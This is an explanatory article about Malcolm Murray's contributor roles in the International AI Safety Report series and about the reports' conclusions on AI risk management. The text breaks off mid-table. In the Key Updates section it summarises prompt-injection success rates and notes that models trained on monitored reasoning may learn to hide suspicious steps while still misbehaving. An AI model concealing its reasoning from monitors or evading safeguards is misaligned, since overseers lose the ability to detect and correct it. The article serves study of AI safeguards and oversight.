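# Malcolm Murray and the International AI Safety Report

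## The report series and Murray's recorded role in it

The International AI Safety Report is a series of government-backed reviews of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. So far the series consists of an interim report (May 2024), a first full edition (January 2025), two shorter Key Updates (October and November 2025) and a second full edition (February 2026). Malcolm Murray, head of research at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, was in the writing groups for both Key Updates and was one of three chapter leads for the second edition. The contributor list for the January 2025 edition does not include Murray among its writers, although Murray is often described as one.

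### Where the series came from and who writes it

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, traces the mandate to a resolution that 30 countries, the EU and the UN made there. The inspiration was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that sums up climate research for governments. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out six months after the summit, in time for the AI Seoul Summit.

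The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributors, of whom governments and international bodies nominated only the Expert Advisory Panel. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, blurs this distinction by describing all 96 as experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the edition's original web page, rounds the number up to 100 but describes the structure correctly.

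The Key Updates began because a yearly report was too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025) that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

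The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is written and reviewed. A team of more than 30 people writes the report under the chair, the lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers drawn from leading researchers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and their leads consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so they decide which changes to make.

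Governments' nominees on the panel give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. The UK government, which started the process and supplies part of the secretariat, agreed to the scientists' complete independence, as Bengio notes in the foreword to the first edition.

The writers also make no specific policy recommendations. Both full editions include a line to that effect, and the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) repeats it when introducing the November 2025 document. This rule matters more for Murray than for most of the academics involved, because making policy recommendations is part of Murray's job at SaferAI.

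### Murray's professional background

Murray worked in corporate risk management before moving into AI. The Org's *Malcolm Murray*, an online career profile, lists Murray at the research and advisory firm Gartner from June 2015 to August 2023. Trends Group's *Malcolm Murray* gives the fuller job title of managing vice president and chief of research for enterprise risk management and internal audit. Enterprise risk management tracks risks across a whole organisation rather than department by department, and internal audit checks whether the organisation's controls work. After Gartner, Murray spent a year as a research affiliate at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), working on risk assessment tools for the most advanced AI, and then joined SaferAI in September 2024.

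Murray is also a "superforecaster". The Good Judgment Project, a research tournament in forecasting world events, gave that title to its most accurate participants. In *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, an interview with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, Murray recalls scoring in the top 2% in the third season. GovAI's *Malcolm Murray* dates his qualification to 2014.

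The SaferAI post is current. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) lists SaferAI as Murray's affiliation and gives a SaferAI address for correspondence. The contributor list of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026) has the same affiliation. Murray's exact title varies slightly between sources. GovAI's people page has "Head of Research", while Good Judgment uses "Research Lead".

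The September paper also gives a fair idea of Murray's research interests. It covers risk modelling, which Jackson and colleagues describe as mapping the causal pathways from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and severe each pathway is. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that the field has no agreed state of the art.

### The contributor lists, in order

Every document in the series opens with a list of contributors by role. The interim report of May 2024 lists a writing group of sixteen, including the lead writer, and neither Murray nor SaferAI appears on its contributor pages. The secretariat thanks GovAI, where Murray was then an affiliate, among other UK organisations, but this is the only connection, and nothing suggests that he took part.

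The January 2025 edition has a much longer list, with a scientific lead, a lead writer, a writing group of 28, senior advisers, the government nominees, the secretariat and a short paragraph of special thanks to individuals. Murray is in none of these groups, but SaferAI is listed as one of 19 civil society organisations that reviewed the report.

Murray quite possibly reviewed the report for SaferAI. Murray had become head of research about three months before the writing period ended on 5 December 2024, and with two decades of experience in risk, would have been an obvious choice to review a report with a long section on risk management. But the secretariat listed the reviewing organisations without naming the individual reviewers, and no statement from Murray or SaferAI identifies them. Even if Murray did read a draft, that would make Murray a reviewer rather than one of the report's writers.

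Murray's name first appears in the First Key Update, published in October 2025, as one of sixteen members of the writing group under lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. That update dealt mainly with new AI capabilities and what they mean for particular risks. A month later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management, Murray's own field. Murray was again in the writing group, which had eleven members.

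Murray is a chapter lead in the February 2026 edition, along with Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford. The three come directly below the two lead writers and above four "core writers" and a writing group of 24. All seven chapter leads and core writers had worked on both Key Updates. A standing team seems to have formed during 2025 and continued into the second edition, with Murray in it from the first update onward.

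| Document | Date | Murray's listed role | SaferAI as a listed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | None | No |
| First edition | January 2025 | None | Yes, civil society |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Writing group | No |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Writing group | No |
| Second edition | February 2026 | Chapter lead | Yes, civil society |

SaferAI reviewed the second edition while its head of research was helping to lead the writing. GovAI and the Alan Turing Institute also reviewed it and had staff in the 2026 writing group.

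The lists probably leave some helpers out. The Australian Government's page for the Second Key Update credits four Australian organisations as civil society and industry contributors, but none of them appears on the document's own contributor page. A missing name therefore doesn't prove that someone had no contact with a draft. However, the January 2025 edition's list of 28 named writers and their two leads is about the best evidence there could be on whether Murray was one of its writers.

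The mistake is easy to make because both full editions have the same title. The Key Updates of autumn 2025 are also formally updates to the 2025 report, so anyone who worked on them worked, in a loose sense, on "the 2025 report". Mentions of Murray's later title also tend to omit the year.

### What Murray has said about the work

Murray has said very little in public about this role. The clearest description comes from Good Judgment, whose introduction to its interview with Murray uses the title "Chapter Lead for the International AI Safety Report" and describes Murray as a core part of the team leading the work of 100 experts. The interview is undated, but Murray refers in it to a 2016 forecast as ten years old, which suggests it took place in 2026. The title "Chapter Lead" also suggests 2026, since the January 2025 edition had no chapter leads.

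The interviewer then asks how forecasting has shaped Murray's approach to AI safety, listing the report among several current roles. Murray instead discusses Delphi studies, in which a group of experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Murray describes running these studies to quantify AI risks, using rules borrowed from superforecasting, under which participants discuss the questions as a group and must write out their rationales for the others. In one session, a superforecaster came in to challenge the thinking of experts on cyber and biological risk. The answer shows how Murray thinks about risk but doesn't identify which pages of the report Murray wrote.

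Murray published twelve posts in a personal newsletter, *Minimizing Uncertainty*, between June 2024 and May 2025. None has the report in its title, including one on OpenAI's o3 model that went out eleven days before the report's first edition. The biography in AI Frontiers' *Malcolm Murray*, which accompanies an April 2025 article on AI risk management, mentions Murray's position at SaferAI and superforecasting but not the report. Short biographies leave out plenty, so this omission is weak evidence on its own. Still, someone who had just helped write an international report on AI safety would surely be tempted to mention it beside such an article, and the omission is consistent with the contributor list.

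### Which chapter, and how much credit

The 2026 edition has three chapter leads and three chapters: background on general-purpose AI, risks, and risk management. Neither the contributor page nor Good Judgment links Murray to a specific chapter, and no other public source appears to do so. Each lead probably took one chapter, and Murray's career suggests it was risk management in Murray's case.

Risk management is the better guess for the chapter Murray led, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Murray is listed third among the chapter leads and risk management is the third chapter, but the names are in alphabetical order. Murray also worked on the Second Key Update, which focuses on risk management, but so did Andriushchenko and Bucknall. The middle chapter is also plausible, because it covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other dangers, and Murray's Delphi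 studies brought in experts on those two subjects.

Even if this is correct, a chapter lead did not write the whole chapter. The risk management chapter has five sections, including one on technical safeguards and monitoring. According to a machine-generated summary by StationLM, Stephen Casper of MIT led that section. The summary covers an interview that Casper and Clare gave about the report, The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). A machine-generated summary is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible, and it would mean that someone listed in the ordinary writing group led a section of the chapter. The report itself does not show who led each section, because its chapters and sections are unsigned.

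The reports' disclaimers also limit what can be attributed to Murray. In the interim report, the first edition and the First Key Update, the disclaimer is that the text "does not represent" what Bengio, any single writer or adviser, or any of the governments backing the work thinks. From November 2025 the wording is "does not necessarily represent", which allows that a particular writer may agree with a particular passage but does not identify either. All versions place ultimate responsibility with the chair. The first edition adds that its contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". A sentence in these reports is therefore one that a large group was willing to publish under Bengio's authority, and quoting it as Murray's opinion would be a mistake even if Murray drafted it.

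## What the January 2025 report concluded about risk management

Murray is not a named writer of the January 2025 edition, but its account of risk management is the baseline for the documents Murray did work on. Section 3.1, an overview of about ten pages, sets out the terms, the available methods and their weaknesses. Bengio and the writing group judged techniques for managing the risks of general-purpose AI to be "nascent". They concluded that in many cases even the best techniques have serious limitations and do not provide the numerical risk estimates or guarantees that other safety-critical industries can give.

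### Definitions and the five stages

The International AI Safety Report defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm that arises from developing, deploying or using AI. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, such as loss of life, injury, social disruption or environmental damage. For example, a chatbot explaining to a user how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. Quantifying the risk also requires estimating how many people would try to use the explanation, how many would succeed, and how many others would die as a result.

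Risk management is the systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and monitoring risks. The International AI Safety Report divides it into five connected stages and lists practices that support each one.

| Stage | What it involves | Two of the listed practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Finding and describing risks | Risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories; Delphi studies |
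| Assessment | Working out the nature and level of a risk | Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; audits |
| Evaluation | Comparing the result with set criteria to decide whether the risk is tolerable | Risk thresholds; risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and impact |
| Mitigation | Choosing and applying measures that reduce the risk | Defence in depth; safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe |
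| Governance | Tying these decisions to an organisation's strategy and making people accountable for them | Incident reporting; risk registers, which record each risk, its owner and the plan for it |

The complete table lists 26 practices. Two of them, the Delphi study and the "three lines of defence", are close to Murray's own work. The three lines of defence are a company structure that separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit it. Both practices are standard tools, so their inclusion isn't evidence that Murray contributed to the text.

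The stage name "evaluation" is confusing. In AI, the word usually means testing a model, while in risk management it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A company can run hundreds of model tests without ever making that decision.

The International AI Safety Report also calls for risk management to begin at the design stage rather than once a model is finished, and to include people from outside the scientific community, because even the terms "risk" and "safety" raise the question of whose safety is at stake.

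### How mature the methods were

Many of the 26 practices in the table are there because other industries use them. The example for scenario analysis comes from the energy sector, and the example for the bowtie method, a diagram of what leads up to an accident and what follows from it, comes from oil companies. The International AI Safety Report found that most risk management efforts for general-purpose AI were not yet validated, standardised or widely used. It identified two main gaps in the evidence: how great the risks are, and how much any of these mechanisms reduces them in real conditions.

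The first gap makes it hard to rank risks. Standard guidance is to start with the most likely or most damaging ones, but scientists often disagree about how likely or severe a given AI risk is. The danger from misuse, for example, depends partly on how skilled the attackers are, and a laboratory test of a model can't measure that.

Policymakers also had no settled view of who should be responsible for managing risks. Data suppliers, cloud companies, model developers and the platforms that host models can each do things that the others can't. The International AI Safety Report added that companies' incentives may not favour thorough risk assessment and management.

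In a later section, on risk identification and assessment, the International AI Safety Report found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe or likely the harms of general-purpose AI are. Developers mostly built a model, ran many tests on it and then tried to estimate risk from the scores. Unlike traditional safety engineers, they often did not analyse causes and consequences before finishing the design.

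This judgement has held up fairly well. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature stage by stage and found that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. They also noted that most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

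### The evaluation gap and competitive pressure

Section 3.2 of the 2025 edition gives six technical reasons why progress is difficult: AI agents act with little human oversight, general-purpose systems have too many uses to test them all, developers understand little of how their models work inside, harmful behaviour persists despite training against it, tests are immature, and a flaw in one popular system can reach millions of users at once. The International AI Safety Report calls the weakness of the tests an "evaluation gap", meaning that safety evaluations aren't thorough enough to support the laws and company commitments that rely on them. A model can pass every current test and still be unsafe. For example, users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. Red-teaming helps because testers adapt their attacks to the system, but failing to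 find a flaw doesn't show that the system has none.

The societal obstacles are the slow pace of regulation, competitive pressure, society's growing dependence on a few companies, and a lack of transparency that makes legal liability hard to establish. Training a leading model is very expensive (the writers cite an estimate of $40 million for GPT-4), but answering one more query costs a few cents, so a company that gets ahead can take much of the market. This gives companies a strong incentive to cut testing short if that could put them ahead. The writers admit that direct studies of safety spending in AI were lacking, and that a company could also lose its users' trust by releasing a model recklessly. They base their argument on economic theory and examples from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures.

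Governments face a related problem, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, the measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may catch society unprepared.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

One way out of the dilemma is to agree in advance on what would trigger action. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure.

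A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know the figure long before any harm could occur, but the International AI Safety Report calls it an unreliable proxy for risk.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability. The International AI Safety Report cites Anthropic's policy, which required extra safeguards once a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining or using weapons of mass destruction. Developers can test for this, at least to some extent, and by January 2025 they were increasingly adopting such thresholds voluntarily.

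A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself. The 2025 edition takes the idea from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a GovAI paper that Murray did not co-write. In that paper's example, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 states that a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment, because capability is only one of several indicators of risk. For example, two companies might have models with identical knowledge of biology, but one checks its customers' identities and monitors what they ask, while the other lets anyone download its model. Capability tests would give the same result for both models, but the risks would differ. Koessler and colleagues add that risk also depends on how many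 people want to do harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

Even so, they don't recommend that companies switch to risk thresholds outright. Such thresholds put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, and a company that sets its limit beforehand will find it harder to justify accepting a bad result. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a hard numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As a compromise, they suggest that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

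This seems sensible, but the middle step requires a model of how a capability leads to harm, and few such models existed in January 2025. There has been some progress since. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits on misuse that would be comparable across companies. It uses expected harm as the basic measure and draws on a risk-modelling method by Murray and co-authors. For biological risks, though, there was still too little evidence to support a number.

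### The comparison with nuclear power

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report uses nuclear regulation as its main example of risk thresholds. Some regulators require reactor operators to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe specified accidents are, and to keep the estimates for certain events below a set limit. The report favors this arrangement because a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, in a form that the public and outside experts can examine. The report described the approach as "not yet typical" for general-purpose AI because the risks were so hard to quantify.

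The method goes back to a 1975 US study of reactor safety, according to Jackson and colleagues. Analysts break an accident down into smaller events, estimate a probability for each and combine them. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 500, and in 1 of every 10 such failures the staff can't restore power before the core overheats. Multiplying the three gives one damaged core per 100,000 years of operation.

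An analyst can compare that figure with a limit. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy paper gives the US goal for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which the invented plant would easily meet. Koessler and colleagues describe two limits that British regulators use. Regulators consider a yearly risk of more than 1 in 10,000 that a plant kills a member of the public unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle common in British safety law.

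The 2025 edition makes the system sound a little more mechanical than it is, at least in the United States. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that the US regulator never decides on the basis of these estimates alone, but also considers safety margins, layered protection and compliance with existing rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, some critics pointed out that the estimates implied far fewer major accidents than had occurred, and that no assessment had predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues report that one of the regulator's commissioners thought the first complaint oversimplified the statistics and the second misunderstood what the models are for. Still, nuclear engineers treat their numbers as one input among several, and AI developers have even more reason to do so.

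*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why AI is harder to assess than other engineered systems. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. They have few past accidents to learn from. And a capable AI system, unlike a pump, may find ways to fail that its assessors never imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down every assumption.

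*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction had yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Regulators have started to ask for risk modelling, however. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term.

### Defence in depth

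The 2025 edition describes defence in depth as a prominent and helpful strategy for general-purpose AI. The strategy is to use several safeguards when no single one can be shown to be good enough. The report compares this to preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes but together prevent many infections. For AI, these safeguards can extend well beyond the model. For instance, a developer might leave certain DNA sequences out of the training data, while suppliers control who can buy the laboratory equipment needed for an attack.

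A hypothetical example shows why layering safeguards is attractive. Suppose a company has three safeguards against misuse that fail independently, and each stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 get past the first safeguard, 40 get past the second, and 8, or 0.8%, get past all three.

This result assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attempts use a trick that defeats all three, such as disguised wording that none of them detects. Each safeguard would still stop 80% of the 1,000 attempts when tested alone, so the company's test results would look the same as before. But those 50 attempts would all succeed, along with about 4 of the others, raising the total to roughly 5.4%, nearly seven times the earlier figure. If the safeguards shared every weakness, 20% would get through, and the second and third would add nothing.

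The 2025 edition specifies that the layers should be independent, but section 3.1 doesn't examine whether AI safeguards are. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave safely against seven general ways of failing. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and covers training and design methods, not monitoring or outside controls. Layers of very different kinds may come closer to the independence the arithmetic requires, because a supplier's refusal to sell laboratory equipment probably won't fail for the same reasons as a chatbot's safety training.

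The January 2025 International AI Safety Report cautions that layered safeguards, which are designed to prevent accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, are generally not enough to manage systemic risks such as job losses or the dependence of whole sectors on a few AI companies. These harms can occur when systems work properly and customers break no rules, so there is nothing for a safeguard to block. For example, a filter that stops questions about nerve agents does not prevent a translator from losing all their clients to a chatbot.

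## The two Key Updates of 2025

The two Key Updates are the first documents in the series that name Murray as a writer. They came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to the official press release carried by AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). By then the January edition was out of date in places. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These were new in January and nobody knew how much they would matter, but by October millions of people used them every day. Over the same months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

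The First Key Update covers these gains in capability and what they mean for particular risks. Its main point for risk management is that three developers strengthened their safeguards without proof that they needed to. Anthropic could neither show nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it saw the model's technical knowledge as an early warning sign. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested. In one test, models could troubleshoot virology lab protocols better than 94% of the experts, but researchers still disagreed about whether this would help a realistic attacker.

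### Safeguards and the ten-attempt figure

The Second Key Update, *Technical Safeguards and Risk Management*, has two parts. The first covers the methods developers use to stop models from being misused or malfunctioning, and the second covers the policies companies and governments have built around those methods.

Bengio and colleagues sort the methods into those used during training, when a developer builds the model into a product, and after release. Developers increasingly combined all three, a strategy called defence in depth. Researchers had made progress on each kind, but all had known weaknesses. For instance, removing harmful material from the training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The datasets are also so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything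 harmful. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but if they then train the model on what they find, it may learn to omit the suspicious steps and still produce the bad output. Safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were still immature.

The update reports on prompt injection, in which attackers design inputs to get a model past its safeguards. According to developers' own figures, the success rate of these attacks fell slightly across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The data come from Zou, Lin and colleagues, who collected more than 60,000 successful attacks through a large public competition.

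If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives 1 − *p* = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, so *p* is about 6.7%. A safeguard can therefore stop 93% of attempts and still fail half the time against someone who tries ten times. At the same rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual rates are probably lower because some attacks work quickly in some situations, while in others the model resists however often the attacker tries.

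If the same was true of the earlier models, their average single-attempt success rate was at least 6.7%. At the extreme, the first attempt would always succeed in half the situations, and no attempt would ever succeed in the other half. A single attempt would then succeed 50% of the time, and nine more would not raise that rate.

The best models have since become much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a newer benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark.

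Going from one half to 2% is a large improvement, but the two figures come from different tests, and results vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with extra safeguards on. Extra safeguards do help. In one coding test of Opus 4.8, they cut the success rate of single attempts by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

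These figures are also all for one company's models. When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder reported attack rates as high as 92% for competing models from Google and OpenAI.

### What a company framework contains

By November 2025, governments had begun to write rules for general-purpose AI, but most were too new to judge. Companies' own policies had a slightly longer history. A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a company's published policy on how it will test, monitor and control its most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies then committed to publishing such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later.

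Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The Australian Government's summary of the update wrongly dates all 12 frameworks to 2025. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023.

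Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, 12 had kept the one to publish a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR still counted 12 frameworks in December 2025, apparently the latest published total.

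The Second Key Update names four common elements of these frameworks. METR's December count gives an idea of how common each one is.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks that include it, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests that try to bring out everything a model can do, so that the company doesn't underestimate the danger | 7 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections | 9 of 12 |
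| Security measures | Protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output | 11 of 12 |
| Mitigations | Responses to a risk, from limiting who can use a model to pausing its development | 12 of 12 for safeguards on use; 8 of 12 for conditions for halting development |

The count shows only whether an element is present, not how good it is. Five of the twelve companies made no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. This still matters because the thresholds depend on those tests, and a company that doesn't test a model thoroughly may never find out that it has crossed a threshold.

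Many of the measures are also voluntary, and companies have a mixed record on voluntary promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by Wang, Huang and colleagues of AI companies' commitments to the White House. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing their model weights. The last result is awkward for the frameworks, since 11 of the 12 promise to protect the weights.

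### How much risk is acceptable

In the update, Bengio and colleagues' main criticism of the frameworks is that companies lacked clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out which capabilities would exceed that level, and choosing protections to match. Many frameworks did not explicitly connect a capability to the harm it could cause in the real world, so their risk thresholds were often implicit. An outsider could infer how much risk a company would tolerate only from how it responded to test results, such as by restricting access or delaying a release.

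In the policy passages that METR reproduces, Anthropic's safeguards are meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" it. Neither phrase specifies how much risk would be left, whereas a nuclear regulator would give a yearly probability.

Microsoft's framework uses descriptions rather than numbers for its thresholds, which the company defends as offering "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. That is fair, given how unreliable estimates of AI risk are, but a company could still explain in words what harm it has in mind and why its safeguards would be enough.

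Bengio and colleagues support the point about implicit thresholds with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* from summer 2025 and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). Murray is one of the framework's six authors, so the criticism is partly one he had already made elsewhere. This doesn't make it wrong, but readers should know that a member of the writing group had a stake in it.

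Later reviews came to similar conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found them so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

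In a case from November 2026, for example, graders of one of Anthropic's biology exercises estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision, and he thinks Anthropic's judgements on such thresholds are usually right. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much higher the number would have had to be to change its decision.

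### Safety cases and the OECD analysis

An AI developer can make such reasoning explicit by setting it out as a safety case, a method from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. The developer might start with the claim that releasing a model won't add an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks, then divide this into two smaller claims: that the model can't carry out certain steps of an attack, and that the company's monitoring would catch users who tried to get help with the rest. It would then support each claim with test results. A critic who doubts the monitoring can challenge that claim directly and see how much of the argument depends on it.

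By November 2025, several leading developers had started to mention safety cases in their frameworks, and some used them, or something equivalent, to justify the protections they planned for particular capability thresholds. But Bengio and colleagues described adoption as limited and inconsistent, and noted that experts disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI. Safety cases also don't settle how much risk is acceptable. The developer in the example still has to define "unacceptable" before anyone can check the argument.

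The update's broadest evidence on what companies do comes from the OECD's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), which covers 20 organisations that took part in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement throughout a system's life. Few published their full methods, and few systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice. The organisations reported on themselves, so their actual practices are probably no better than this and may be worse.

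Bengio and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. The 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that even leading companies with formal frameworks often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. If a model causes harm that a safety case had ruled out, the company may not notice that the safety case was wrong. Staufer, Yang and colleagues found that published evaluation reports leave out so many details that they are hard to interpret.

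### The case for voluntary and varied frameworks

Bengio and colleagues also wrote that voluntary measures may be easier to adapt, and that the differences between frameworks may show which approaches work best, even though they make it harder to coordinate and set standards.

The first point has held up. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November. Few legislatures could revise a law that often. But a company can also use this freedom to weaken its commitments, and outsiders may object to a change without being able to stop it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse some of the changes it made in version 3.0.

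The second point also has some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already used by a peer would score 54%, three times the median. The median company therefore scored about 18% and could improve its score a great deal by copying its peers. But the scores measure the quality of the written policies, and a well-written policy may still fail to prevent harm. To learn which approach prevents the most harm, companies would have to compare their controls with what happens after release, and the OECD found that few do.

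## The risk management chapter of the 2026 report

Chapter 3 of the February 2026 edition is about 50 pages long. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) open it with ten reasons why AI risks are hard to manage. They then cover what companies and governments do about those risks, technical safeguards, the problems of models that anyone can download, and ways to help society withstand harms that still occur. The whole edition is narrower in scope than the 2025 one, covering only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out issues such as bias, privacy and copyright.

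In one new study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a company that looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

Section 3.2, "Risk management practices", is the part closest to Murray's own field, whichever chapter Murray led.

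### Four components and 37 practices

The 2025 edition divided risk management into five stages and listed 26 practices in one table. The 2026 edition divides it into four components, each with its own table, and lists 37 practices.

| Component | Practices listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 7 | Forecasting; threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about; bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws |
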